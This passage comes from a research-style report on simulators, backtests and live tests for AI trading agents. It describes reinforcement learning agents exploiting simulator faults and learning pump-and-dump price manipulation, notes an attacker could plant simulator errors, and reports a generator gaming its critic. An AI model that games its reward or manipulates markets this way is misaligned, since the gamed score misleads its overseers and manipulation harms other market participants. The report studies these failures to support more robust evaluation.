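|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.400 | 0.218 | 0.238 |
| Time between events | 0.651 | 0.515 | 0.281 |
| Order price relative to mid price | 0.436 | 0.281 | 0.169 |
| Volume waiting to buy | 0.460 | 0.296 | 0.386 |
| Volume waiting to sell | 0.391 | 0.380 | 0.360 |

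TradeFM is clearly better on timing and order prices, but the much smaller Hawkes model is better on spreads and on the volume waiting to buy. TradeFM's weakness on spreads matters because they are a large part of what an execution agent pays. The test runs were also only 1,024 events long. For a heavily traded share, that covers two to five minutes, far less than the half-hour sale described earlier.

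FlowLOB came closest to the real price and volume distributions in 30 of 32 comparisons at intervals of 0.1 and 1 second, including on a share that was not in its training data. At 10 seconds, the zero-intelligence model matched prices better. Changing one of the four settings moved the output towards the requested conditions in 42 of 48 cases, although some of these were practically ties.

Replaying recorded data is hard to beat on tests like these. For shares in the chipmaker AMD, Nigmatulin and colleagues measured an average K–S distance of 0.060 for replay, 0.106 to 0.171 for five neural generators and 0.328 to 0.477 for four equation-based models. Replay also beat all nine models on the other four stocks they tested. But replay cannot react to the agent's orders, and these scores don't capture that limitation because they compare markets without the agent. Measuring how a simulator responds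 to the agent's orders requires a different kind of test.

### Who supplies the data and the code

The table lists an example of each source, with the suppliers and maintainers whose data or code an attacker might try to alter.

| Source | Can it react to the agent? | Data supplier | Who maintains the code | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price bars (FinRL-Meta) | No | Yahoo Finance and more than 30 other sources | AI4Finance Foundation | The agent's trades do not move prices |
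| Market replay (JAX-LOB with recorded orders) | Only by using up waiting orders | LOBSTER, from NASDAQ records | University of Oxford researchers | Other traders would have sent the same orders anyway |
| Equations (Jerome and Savani) | Only as the equations specify | None, or past data for estimating parameters | University of Liverpool researchers | The equations include the effects that matter |
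| Programmed traders (ABIDES) | Yes, through the traders' rules | Historical prices or a random process | Georgia Tech researchers originally; JPMorgan hosts a version | The programmed traders behave like real ones |
| Generated orders (TradeFM) | Yes, through learned patterns | Proprietary US order data | JPMorgan researchers | Patterns in past orders still hold when the agent trades |
| Generated snapshots (FlowLOB) | Not directly | Hong Kong Exchange records | Researchers at Simudyne, a simulation company, and King's College London | Recent snapshots and four settings describe the market well enough |

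## Do simulated markets respond to an agent's orders as real ones do?

Simulated markets mostly do not respond to an agent's orders as real ones do. In a market replay, other traders do not respond at all. In the neural generators that researchers have tested, they respond too strongly, and the price does not recover afterwards. An agent that trains in either kind of market learns the wrong cost of trading.

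### The square-root law

Researchers compare simulators with a regularity found in shares, futures and currencies. The square-root law gives the average price change that a metaorder causes:

$$I = \sigma\,Y\left(\frac{Q}{V}\right)^{0.5}$$

$I$ is the expected price change from the start to the end of the metaorder. $\sigma$ is the daily volatility, the typical size of a day's price move. $Q$ is the number of shares in the metaorder, and $V$ is the number the whole market trades in a day. $Y$ is a constant called the amplitude, which Nigmatulin and colleagues put at about 0.5 for real markets.

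Suppose daily volatility is 2 per cent (200 basis points) and a fund sells 1 per cent of the daily volume. The square root of 0.01 is 0.1, so with a coefficient of 0.5 the impact is 200 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 10 basis points. The price falls gradually during the sale, so the fund's average sale price is about 6.7 basis points below the starting price. An order four times as large would move the price only twice as far, by 20 basis points.

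The exponent in the square-root price impact law is well established. Sato and Kanazawa (2024) measured it in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, using eight years of records covering every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Across 2,299 measurements, the average exponent was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. Simulated data with an exponent of exactly 0.5 gave the same average and nearly as much variation, so most of the differences between stocks are probably noise.

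The amplitude is less certain. In Tokyo it averaged 0.84 across stocks and 1.5 across individual traders. For Apple shares, *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) gives 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for bias. With these values, the impact in the example could be from 7 to 30 basis points.

*The "double" square-root law* (2025) describes a test on Tokyo data. The researchers shuffled the traders' identities to create artificial metaorders, which had the same impact as real ones. This suggests that the impact comes from the orders themselves, not from what the trader knows about the company. If so, a simulator could reproduce it without modelling why anyone trades.

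Part of the impact is temporary. Nigmatulin and colleagues cite studies in which impact falls to about two-thirds of its peak within one to two times the metaorder's duration, and to about half after ten times that duration.

### How the wrong cost changes the agent's trading

When a simulator replays recorded orders, other traders do not react to the agent's trades, so the agent never bears the cost of their reaction. Coletta, Jerome and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments*, tested this with a program that bought steadily for five minutes and accounted for about 70 per cent of trading. The price rose more in the replay than in their reactive simulator, because fewer new sell orders replaced the ones the program had used up. After the program stopped, the recorded orders kept arriving at the old prices and quickly brought the price back down.

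An agent trained in such a market can learn to trade in bursts, pausing briefly between them to let the price recover. In a real market, much of the price impact of one burst would remain when the next began.

An agent trained on replay can also learn to trade too much. Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, simulated a strategy that trades on a price forecast. Raising the limit on the strategy's position always raised its profit when the simulation left out the market's reaction to its orders, but when the reaction was included, profit levelled off or fell once the position was large enough.

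Developers still train agents this way. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026), from October, uses historical replay and acknowledges the omission.

A simulator that overstates impact has the opposite effect. With $Y = 4$, the sale in the example would move the price by 80 basis points instead of 10. Suppose the agent pays a penalty of 20 basis points for each share it fails to sell. In the real market, even the last share costs only 10 basis points to sell, so the agent should sell everything. In the simulator, the cost reaches 20 basis points once the agent has sold one-sixteenth of the order, so it learns to stop there and pay the penalty on the rest.

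Underestimating impact usually costs more than overestimating it. Suppose a trader correctly expects a price to rise by 10 basis points and keeps buying until the expected impact of its orders equals that gain. For simplicity, assume the impact has disappeared by the time the forecast comes true.

| Amplitude the trader assumes (true value 0.5) | Size of purchase, as share of daily volume | Result, relative to the best possible profit |
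|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4% | A loss four times as large |
| 0.5 | 1% | The best possible profit |
| 4 | 0.016% | About 4% of that profit |

*The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2023) found a similar asymmetry using about 190,000 metaorders from Capital Fund Management, an investment firm. The study varied the shape of the impact curve and how fast impact fades. Errors that made the trader too cautious reduced profits, while errors that made it too aggressive could cause a loss even when the forecast was good.

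The speed at which an order's effect on the price fades is especially hard to estimate. An estimate that was wrong by a factor of ten reduced the model's statistical fit by less than 2 per cent, but such errors can greatly affect profit. If the simulated price recovers too quickly, the agent trades too aggressively. If the price never recovers, the agent gains nothing by pausing, so it has less reason to spread out a sale.

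### The LOB-Impact Benchmark

Nigmatulin and colleagues released the LOB-Impact Benchmark in October 2026 to measure these responses directly. They tested five neural networks that generate order messages, each with 55 to 120 million parameters, on five NASDAQ stocks.

Each run started from a stretch of real messages from January 2026, a month that was not in the training data. The researchers inserted a metaorder of 100 market orders, each of the stock's median size (17 to 31 shares), spaced so that the metaorder made up 10 per cent of all market orders. For the chipmaker AMD, the network generated about 400 messages between inserted orders, or 40,000 in total. For each network and stock, the researchers did 1,024 runs with purchases and 1,024 with sales, and took half the difference between the two price changes. This cancelled any drift in the simulated price that was unrelated to the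 metaorder.

Some of the remaining price change is mechanical, because the metaorder uses up waiting orders. The researchers therefore repeated every run with the same starting data and random seeds, but hid the inserted orders from the network. These orders still filled in the simulated book, but the network generated its messages without them. In all 25 combinations of network and stock, the peak impact was at least three times as large when the orders were not hidden, and in 16 it was more than ten times as large. Most of the impact therefore came from the network's response.

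That response was unrealistic in both shape and size:

| Stock | Exponent, across five networks | Amplitude $Y$, across five networks |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | 0.66–0.93 | 2.2–8.6 |
| Microsoft | 0.63–0.86 | 3.1–8.8 |
| Alphabet | 0.73–1.21 | 1.7–12.6 |
| Nvidia | 0.97–1.15 | 7.4–19.1 |
| Electronic Arts | 0.84–1.12 | 12–50 |
| Real markets, from earlier studies | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

All 25 confidence intervals for the exponent exclude 0.5. With an exponent near 1, doubling an order doubles its impact, whereas under the square-root law it raises the impact by only about 41 per cent. Uncertainty about the real amplitude does not explain the gap either, since 22 of the 25 simulated amplitudes were above 3. The errors were largest for Electronic Arts, the only one of the five stocks missing from the training data.

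To see whether the price recovered, the researchers inserted ten orders and then waited ten times as long as those orders had taken. No network showed credible recovery. On AMD, four of the five simulated prices ended 15 to 36 per cent beyond the peak impact, still moving in the direction of the metaorder. The fifth ended 12 per cent below the peak, but that network's prices also drifted heavily without any inserted orders, so the fall may not have been a recovery.

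Simpler simulators had different faults. On AMD, the queue-reactive model had an amplitude of only 0.09. Espana and colleagues trained their execution agent in this type of model. The basic zero-intelligence and Hawkes models showed no measurable impact law. Replays with a hand-written reaction had amplitudes of 0.96 to 1.46, which were closer to the real one, but their exponents were also too high.

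Simulators that scored well on ordinary realism tests did not always respond realistically to orders. For Microsoft stock, the networks that best matched the statistics of real data tended to have exponents further from 0.5, though with only five networks this could be chance. For Alphabet, across all the simulators, those that matched the statistics better tended to have exponents closer to 0.5.

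Nigmatulin and colleagues suggest that too few new orders arrive to replace those the metaorder uses up. In a real book, each order's effect on the price partly fades before the next order, so 100 orders have much less than 100 times the effect of one. They tentatively attribute the shortage to how few past messages the networks use. Three of the networks use the last 500 messages, far fewer than the 40,000 in an AMD metaorder. The other two use the last 4,000 and did no better, but that is still too few to test the explanation properly.

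They conclude that today's generators are unsuitable for training execution agents, because they can reward order schedules that would do badly in a real market. This casts doubt on the proposal by Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues to train execution agents in TradeFM, although TradeFM was not in the benchmark.

The benchmark's developers acknowledge its limits. It covers one month, one exchange, one participation rate and one order size per stock, and it inserts only market orders. The exponent depends on these choices, and an unusual month could move it outside the confidence intervals. The reference values come from other studies, not from real metaorders in the same five stocks. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but these limits are unlikely to explain both the lack of recovery and amplitudes many times the real one.

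### How an agent learns a simulator's errors

Coletta and colleagues showed in 2023 that a trading agent can find and exploit such errors on its own. They studied LOBGAN, a simulator that uses a neural network to generate orders. The network was trained against a second one that tried to tell its orders from real ones. LOBGAN uses only a few summary figures from the order book, including the spread and the book imbalance, which is the buy side's share of the volume waiting at the best prices.

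LOBGAN's response to market orders looked realistic. The price rose quickly at first and then more slowly, and after the metaorder ended, the price impact fell to about two-thirds of its peak. But large limit orders moved the price even more than market orders did, because LOBGAN relied too heavily on the book imbalance.

The researchers wrote three simple strategies that made money from LOBGAN's faults:

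- A basic market maker posted equal buy and sell orders at a fixed distance from the best prices and updated them every five seconds. It made steady profits at a range of distances. Real market makers also make money, but the researchers considered it unrealistic for such a crude strategy to do so this reliably.
- Another strategy kept a buy order for 200 shares just below the best bid and a much smaller sell order on the other side. The large order raised the book imbalance, which pushed the price up while the strategy accumulated shares. It then sold them all at a profit.
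- The last strategy used the way LOBGAN sets prices. LOBGAN places each new sell order relative to the best ask, so a small sell order at a lower price dragged later sell orders down with it. The strategy profited by selling a larger quantity before the price fell further.

They then trained a reinforcement learning agent in LOBGAN without giving it any information about the simulator's faults. Its only inputs were the number of shares it held and the current spread, and it could choose among 15 ways of posting orders. When the spread was wide, it behaved like the basic market maker. When it held many shares, it posted a large buy order that pushed the price up, much as the second strategy did. When it had sold more shares than it owned, it posted a large sell order to push the price down.

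The agent needed no attacker to lead it to these faults. If $J(\pi)$ is the reward a policy would earn in the real market, its reward in the simulator is

$$\hat{J}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \varepsilon(\pi)$$

where $\varepsilon(\pi)$ is the simulator's error for that policy. Training looks for the highest $\hat{J}$ and cannot tell which part of it is real. Suppose a sound policy earns 3 dollars a trade in both markets, while another loses 5 in the real market but gains 10 in the simulator. Training will favour the second policy, and a more thorough search is more likely to find policies like it. An attacker who alters a simulator only has to add one more error for this search to find.

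In a second experiment, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, simulated a market in which an order of size $v$ permanently moves the price in proportion to $v^{0.1}$. Buying one share 20 times therefore raises the price by 20 units, while selling 20 shares at once lowers it by only 1.35. The agent did not know this formula, but after 500 training episodes it had learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything in the last one, a pattern known as pump and dump.

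The strategy was profitable at moderate volatility, even after the model's trading costs. At the highest volatility tested, which was estimated from Microsoft shares, it made no statistically significant profit. Noise can therefore keep an agent from finding a simulator's faults, although many more training episodes may help.

Such a strategy may work only in the simulator, in which case the agent will probably lose money when it trades in a real market. If the strategy also works in a real market, the agent may have learned illegal manipulation.

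### Building simulators that are harder to exploit

A developer who writes a simulator's equations can rule out some faults mathematically. *Optimal execution with nonlinear transient market impact* (2014) defines price manipulation as a round trip (a set of trades that ends with the starting number of shares) that is expected to make a profit. Only certain combinations of how orders move the price and how that effect fades rule out such trades, so the developer can choose from those.

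Noble and colleagues added a realistic reaction to a queue-reactive model in this way. Their simulator keeps a running total of recent trades:

$$\phi_t = \sum_{t_k<t}\left(1+\frac{t-t_k}{\tau}\right)^{-3/2}\varepsilon_k\sqrt{V_k}$$

Trade $k$ occurred at time $t_k$ with size $V_k$, measured in typical order sizes, and $\varepsilon_k$ is +1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale. The constant $\tau$ is 50 seconds. When recent purchases make $\phi_t$ positive, the simulator multiplies the weight on a sale by $e^{m\phi_t}$, with $m = 0.036$. A purchase of 25 times the typical order size initially raises that weight by about 20 per cent, and the increase shrinks to 7 per cent after 50 seconds.

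In 500,000 simulated metaorders, the price impact grew more slowly as the order progressed, and the price partly recovered afterwards. However, Noble and colleagues chose $m$ to match a theoretical square-root curve, so this result shows that the method can reproduce the curve, not that it predicts how a particular stock would respond. They designed the model for shares whose smallest price step is large relative to the price.

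For agents that use options and other instruments to offset risk, *Deep Hedging* (2021) adjusts the probabilities of simulated price paths to remove average gains that an agent could otherwise chase. This guards against false trends in the data, but does not correct how the simulated market responds to the agent's orders.

#### Deliberately harsh simulators

Coletta and colleagues recommend making a simulator too hard rather than too easy, and the asymmetry that Hey and colleagues found supports this advice. *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (2026) takes this approach by training a trading agent against an opponent that disturbs the economic inputs to a market generator. The agent made more money and managed risk better than the baselines.

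But a simulator that overstates impact can still let an agent profit from moving the price. Suppose a purchase raises the price by 10 basis points, and the price then drifts up to 13.6, the same proportional rise that one network produced for AMD. If impact grows linearly with the amount traded, the buyer pays an average of about 5 basis points above the starting price. If a sale of the same size then lowers the price by 10, the average sale price is about 8.6 above the start. The agent would gain 3.6 basis points before the spread by buying, waiting and selling. Nigmatulin and colleagues did not test a round trip like this, but it would be a sensible check before using such a network for training.

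#### Putting trading agents into simulator training

Coletta and colleagues also tried to repair LOBGAN. They first gave it more information about the order book and recent trades. The strategy that exploited the book imbalance then roughly broke even, and the basic market maker lost money. In a second version, they removed the imbalance at the best prices from LOBGAN's inputs. This also stopped both strategies from making a profit, but simulated prices then moved by more than 20 per cent from the opening price. In a third version, the imbalance covered a random number of price levels, from one to five. Both strategies lost substantial amounts, and the unrealistic price moves shrank to around 10 per cent.

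These tests used strategies the researchers already knew about, and a newly trained agent might find other faults in the simulator. The researchers therefore propose training agents to exploit the simulator while it is still learning, and penalizing it when an agent makes unrealistic profits. The difficulty is to reduce those profits without making the simulated market less realistic in other ways, and they left this for future work.

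An easier check for a trading firm is to run its existing strategies in the simulator and compare their profits with those from live trading. Coletta and colleagues also suggest testing each new strategy in several simulators and judging it by its worst result, since a strategy that exploits a fault in one simulator may fail in another.

#### Adversarial post-training

In *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (October 2026), Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues added a second stage of training to a generator of orders for Alphabet stock. They trained a separate network, the critic, to distinguish generated sequences from real ones, and trained the generator to produce sequences that the critic can't tell from real ones. At each step, they tried 16 slightly altered versions of the generator on 128 starting points and moved it towards the versions that scored best.

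Across ten runs, the extra training reduced the average error by 17.6 per cent on one measure of realism and 17.0 per cent on another. Errors also built up more slowly, growing 2.3-fold over 500 generated messages, compared with 3.1-fold for the original generator. Continuing the original training with the same amount of computing power brought no improvement. Each run of extra training took 12 hours on a single AI chip, compared with 170 hours for the original training.

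The generator also learned to raise its score from the critic without becoming more realistic. In three longer trial runs, this caused realism to decline after improving for 15 to 20 steps. By step 50, the generator in one run was 25 per cent worse than the original. The researchers therefore decided when to stop training by using a separate measure of realism that did not involve the critic.

The error in the spread grew by 34 per cent, which is a serious drawback for training execution agents. The critic receives the stream of messages but not the order book those messages produce, so it can miss errors like this. Bismuth and colleagues did not test how the improved generator responds to a metaorder. They name realistic market impact as the most important target for future work, and suggest training a critic to reward it directly.

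## How well does success on past data predict live results?

Success on past data predicts live results poorly, and the simulator errors described in the previous section are only part of the reason. A backtest could mislead even if the market never changed after training and the agent's orders never moved a price. Developers test many strategies and keep the luckiest, and information about the test period can leak into the agent or its inputs.

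### The best of 1,000 strategies with no skill

The usual score for a backtest is the Sharpe ratio. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, write it in annual form:

$$SR = \frac{\mu}{\sigma}\sqrt{q}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average return per period above that of a risk-free investment, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those returns, and $q$ is the number of periods in a year. A strategy that earns 0.05 per cent more than a risk-free investment on an average day, with a daily standard deviation of 1 per cent, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.05 × √252, or about 0.8.

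A backtest only estimates the Sharpe ratio. Over one year, the error in the average return is about $\sigma/\sqrt{q}$. The formula multiplies this error by $\sqrt{q}/\sigma$, so the error in the Sharpe ratio is about 1, however often the strategy trades. A strategy with no skill has a true ratio of zero, so its measured ratio is roughly a random draw from a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. About one in 1,000 such strategies will have a measured ratio above 3.1.

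For $N$ independent strategies without skill, Bailey and colleagues approximate the expected ratio of the best one as

$$E[\max\nolimits_N] \approx (1-c)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + c\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve and $c$ is about 0.577. With 10 strategies the result is 1.57. With 1,000 it is 3.26, slightly above the exact value of 3.24. That is a better score than the 2.06 that Liu and Chen's system earned in its best live phase, and it comes from luck alone.

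More data helps slowly, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of years. Over five years, the best of 1,000 configurations would still show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.45 by chance. Bailey and colleagues calculate that a developer with five years of data should try no more than 45 independent configurations, or the best will probably reach a ratio of 1 by chance. By the same formula, trying 1,000 configurations would require more than ten years of data.

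Developers of learning agents can easily reach 1,000 trials, for example by combining ten random seeds, five inventory penalties, five network sizes and four sets of inputs. Many of these agents will trade alike, so the number of independent trials is smaller, and Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating it statistically. But the formula assumes that the strategies were fixed before the test. An agent that trained on the test year has also fitted its policy to chance patterns in that year's data, so its score can be even more inflated.

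Holding back a year for testing does not solve the problem if the developer tries all 1,000 agents on that year and reports the best. A stricter approach is to commit to a strategy before the test data exist. According to Bailey and colleagues, Leinweber and Sisk did this by presenting a strategy at a conference and announcing that they would publish its results on new data six months later.

### Correcting for the search

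The deflated Sharpe ratio raises the bar according to the number of trials. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, designed it to correct for selection and for returns that do not follow a bell curve:

$$DSR = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(\widehat{SR}-SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma_3\,\widehat{SR}+\frac{\gamma_4-1}{4}\,\widehat{SR}^2}}\right)$$

$\widehat{SR}$ is the measured Sharpe ratio per period, not per year, and $T$ is the number of returns. $SR_0$ is the expected highest ratio among $N$ strategies without skill, calculated by scaling the result of the formula above by how much the ratios vary between trials. $\gamma_3$ is the skewness of the returns, which is negative when a strategy makes many small gains and a few large losses, and $\gamma_4$ measures how common extreme returns are. Both matter for a market maker, which can earn small amounts for weeks and then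 lose heavily on its inventory.

Suppose the best of 1,000 independent strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.2 over 252 days, and its returns follow a bell curve. Someone who thought it was the only strategy tested would be 99.9 per cent confident that its true ratio was above zero. But its deflated Sharpe ratio, which adjusts for the number of strategies tried, is only 0.48, so it did about as well as the luckiest of 1,000 useless strategies should. It would need an annual ratio of about 4.9 to reach a deflated ratio of 0.95. The adjustment depends on the developer honestly counting every trial, including abandoned ones, which an outside investor usually cannot check.

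Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2017), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, ask a different question: if a developer picks the best strategy on one part of the data, how often does it turn out worse than average on the rest? fynance's *pbo*, a function in a financial software library, carries out their procedure:

1. Divide the returns of all the strategies into 16 consecutive blocks of time.
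2. Choose eight blocks and find the strategy that did best in them.
3. Rank that strategy against the others in the remaining eight blocks.
4. Repeat for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks.

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the chosen strategy falls in the bottom half of the ranking. If no strategy has any skill, this probability should be about 50 per cent. For a learning agent, the procedure needs data that the agent didn't train on. Otherwise the agent will have trained on both halves, and the estimated probability will be too low.

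### Future data in the inputs

Neither correction detects leakage, because a leak can improve a strategy's results in every block. Leaks occur easily with news. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, also by Wang, uses 2026 data to test a simple rule that buys a stock after a headline about the company beating expectations or raising its outlook, and sells it short after a miss or a cut. When Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points a trade. But 178 of the headlines appeared after the market closed, so the rule traded on them at prices set before they were published. When Wang used publication times and filled orders at the next opening price, the rule lost 6.7 basis points a trade.

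Developers can test for such leaks directly. Wang's benchmark replays an agent's recorded decisions in copies of the market where everything after a chosen day is random. If any input up to that day changes, the agent was receiving future data. This check caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted, provided the chosen days were days on which the agent made decisions. When the days were instead set at fixed points in the year, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data.

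#### Random validation days

Developers compare versions of a model on a validation set, which is data kept out of training. In many fields they can pick this data at random, but doing so is risky in trading, as EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* (2026) illustrates. Everesteer asked AI agents to rank futures contracts by their volatility-adjusted returns over the next 20 days, and scored each ranking by its correlation with the actual ranking.

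The 20-day returns that start on Tuesday and on Wednesday share 19 days. If Tuesday is in the training set and Wednesday is in the validation set, the agent has already trained on most of the period it is being validated on. When validation days were chosen at random, the validation score was more than 0.2 above the score on private test data in 26 of 28 runs, which is a very large error in this field. In Wang's data, the news score that agents relied on had a correlation of only 0.004 with the next five days' returns.

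Chronological validation removed most of the problem. Across 115 runs, the median validation score was 0.009 below the private one. When the instructions also required a gap between the groups of days, no validation score exceeded the private score by more than 0.049.

#### Missing companies

Survivorship bias, the effect of leaving out failed companies, can be large. Wang's benchmark uses 56 of today's large US companies. Holding equal amounts of all 56 would have returned 40.1 per cent in 2020, compared with 17.2 per cent for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. In 2026, close to when the list was made, the same portfolio returned slightly less than the fund. Survivorship bias therefore tends to inflate a backtest's returns most in its oldest years.

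A poorly chosen benchmark can make useless signals look valuable. Wang measured returns after 11 kinds of good and bad news over four holding periods, 88 combinations in all. Returns for 14 of them differed from an index fund's by a statistically significant amount, but only four differed significantly from the average of the 56 stocks studied, about as many as chance would produce.

### Language models that remember the test period

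The leak can come from a language model's own parameters, as an earlier section explained. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* measures how much a model can remember. Given no data, GPT-5.6 Luna guessed how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. For dates after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which is not clearly different from zero.

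To see whether agents profit from such memories, Wang ran each agent twice on the same earnings announcements, once with the company's name and the dates and once with both hidden. An agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash showed the largest effect:

| | Before the training cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per announcement, with names | +32.6 basis points | −25.5 basis points |
| Correct direction, with names | 58% | 45% |
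| Difference that names made to the return | +30.3 basis points | −22.0 basis points |

The fall in profit overstates the effect of memory because the market also changed. Buying before every announcement earned 71.2 basis points per trade in 2020 but lost 32.6 in 2026. The last row is better evidence because it compares two runs on the same announcements. However, for the other three models that ran the whole test, names changed the return by no more than 7 basis points.

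*DatedGPT* (2026) compares models that lack knowledge of the test period with counterparts that have it. This knowledge raised the Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65 for one model and from 0.86 to 1.46 for another, while a third family, ChronoGPT, showed no such gain. The first model achieved most of its measured performance without this knowledge, but other agents seem to depend on it more. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026), citing 2025 work by Li and colleagues, reports that backtested returns often collapse after a model's knowledge cutoff.

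Models trained on price series may be less affected. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) found that none of the models it tested did better on years before their training cutoff. The researchers also limited the selection of favorable results by fixing their main tests in advance and opening the data from January 2025 onwards only once.

The simplest precaution is to test only on data from after the model's cutoff, but the model's knowledge may not stop at a single date. *FinCutBench* (2026) therefore measures a model's financial knowledge month by month and estimates when it starts to decline and when it ends. Testing only on later data also leaves a small sample. In Wang's study, only 75 of the 598 announcements came after every model's cutoff. With a sample that small, an agent must predict the direction correctly more than 62.7 per cent of the time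 for the result to be statistically significant.

### 888 algorithms on new data

The best-known comparison of backtests with later results uses algorithms from Quantopian, a website where members of the public wrote and tested trading algorithms. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) measured how 888 of these algorithms performed on at least six months of market data from after they were written. The test was still a simulation, so it left out some of the difficulties of live trading, but nobody could have fitted the algorithms to data that did not yet exist.

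The Sharpe ratio in the backtest barely predicted later performance, explaining less than 2.5 per cent of the variation between algorithms ($R^2 < 0.025$). Volatility and the largest past loss were more useful predictors. A machine-learning model that combined many features of each backtest reached an $R^2$ of 0.17.

Some of this weakness comes from the short test, because the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio measured over six months is about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5 and each had a five-year backtest free of overfitting, the expected $R^2$ would still be only about 0.06. The low figure alone does not prove that the algorithms were overfitted. Stronger evidence of overfitting is that the gap between the backtest and later performance was larger for algorithms that their developers had backtested more often. Selecting the best result from many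 backtests would produce that pattern, while changes in the market would not obviously do so.

Professional strategies also tend to do worse in live use than in backtests. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* summarises a 2017 paper by Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez on about 215 strategies that investment banks had sold to clients. The median strategy's Sharpe ratio was 73 per cent lower live than in its backtest, and the most complex strategies fell the most. Complex strategies have more settings to tune, so this pattern is also consistent with developers selecting the settings that did best on past data, although live costs and market changes probably contributed.

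### AI agents in live markets

A live test cannot leak future data to the models being tested. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season of Alpha Arena, which gave six leading language models 10,000 dollars each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. The models received only numerical data, not news, and traded without human intervention. Over about two and a half weeks in late 2025, Qwen3 Max gained about 22 per cent and DeepSeek about 5 per cent, while the other four models lost between roughly 30 and 63 per cent.

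The winner's result is weak evidence of skill. Over 17 days, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 4.6, so the best of six unskilled traders with independent results would be expected to show a ratio of nearly 6. The losses are more informative, because an account that loses more than half its value in 17 days was taking far too much risk, however good its forecasts were.

*Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* describes a similar test that Hong Kong University's business school runs in live currency markets. Agents built on ten families of language models, including GPT, Claude and DeepSeek, trade under identical conditions, which makes the comparison between them fair. But all ten go through the same market events, so their results are not ten independent tests of whether AI agents can trade.

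Individual success stories are even weaker evidence. The Los Angeles Times article *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes a software engineer's agent that gained about 7 per cent in 30 days, against about 4.5 per cent for the S&P 500. The money was simulated, the engineer repeatedly overrode the agent to make it take more risk, and the account was down as much as 22 per cent at one point. He did not recommend trusting the agent with real money.

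Longer and broader tests show little sign of an advantage. Liu and Chen's 402-day trial, described earlier, earned less than a passive mix of investments. In AI Street's *Benchmarking AI Agents in Live Markets*, a developer of Agent Arena, a public live test, said that no current system consistently beat buying and holding.

Wang's benchmark, which replays past markets, helps explain why a live return is hard to interpret. All six models lost less than the index in the falling market of 2022, but the agents held on average only 44 per cent of their money in stocks that year, so their smaller losses are not necessarily evidence of skill. Wang therefore calculated each run's alpha, the return left after subtracting what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles would have earned. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3 per cent a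 year.

Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. A live test usually gives each model one account and one run, so much of the ranking could be noise.

### How long a live test must run

The error in an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly $1/\sqrt{y}$ after $y$ years, so an agent reaches the usual threshold of two standard errors when its ratio times $\sqrt{y}$ equals 2:

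| True Sharpe ratio | Years until the expected result reaches two standard errors |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3.2 | 0.4 |

Even after that long, an agent with the stated skill would pass the test only about half the time. Most live tests of AI agents are too short to detect a realistic advantage, so a non-significant result doesn't show that the agent lacks skill. In Wang's benchmark, a single run had to earn an alpha of about 14 per cent a year for its result to be significant.

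A short live test is good at exposing an exaggerated backtest. If an agent really had a Sharpe ratio of 3.2, the chance of a year with no profit would be about 1 in 1,000.

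## What happens when the market changes after training?

A trading agent usually does worse when the market changes after training, and how much worse depends on what changed. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use distribution shift. Training on many different markets helps, as does trading less when conditions look unfamiliar, but both can reduce profit. Most of the evidence comes from simulated or replayed markets.

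### Three kinds of change

For the agent that sells 10,000 shares in 30 minutes, a market change can alter the states the agent sees, how one state leads to the next, or how much an action earns.

A jump in volatility changes the states that the network receives as inputs. If the bid rarely moved more than five cents during a training sale and now moves fifty, the network has to choose actions for inputs that were rare in training.

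New competitors change how the market moves. When the agent sells half of the shares at the best bid, faster traders now cancel their own bids. This change is harder to notice because the order book may look the same before the sale as it did in training. *FineFT* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from cryptocurrency data, where the same indicator reading came before price falls in mid-October and before rises in the following weeks.

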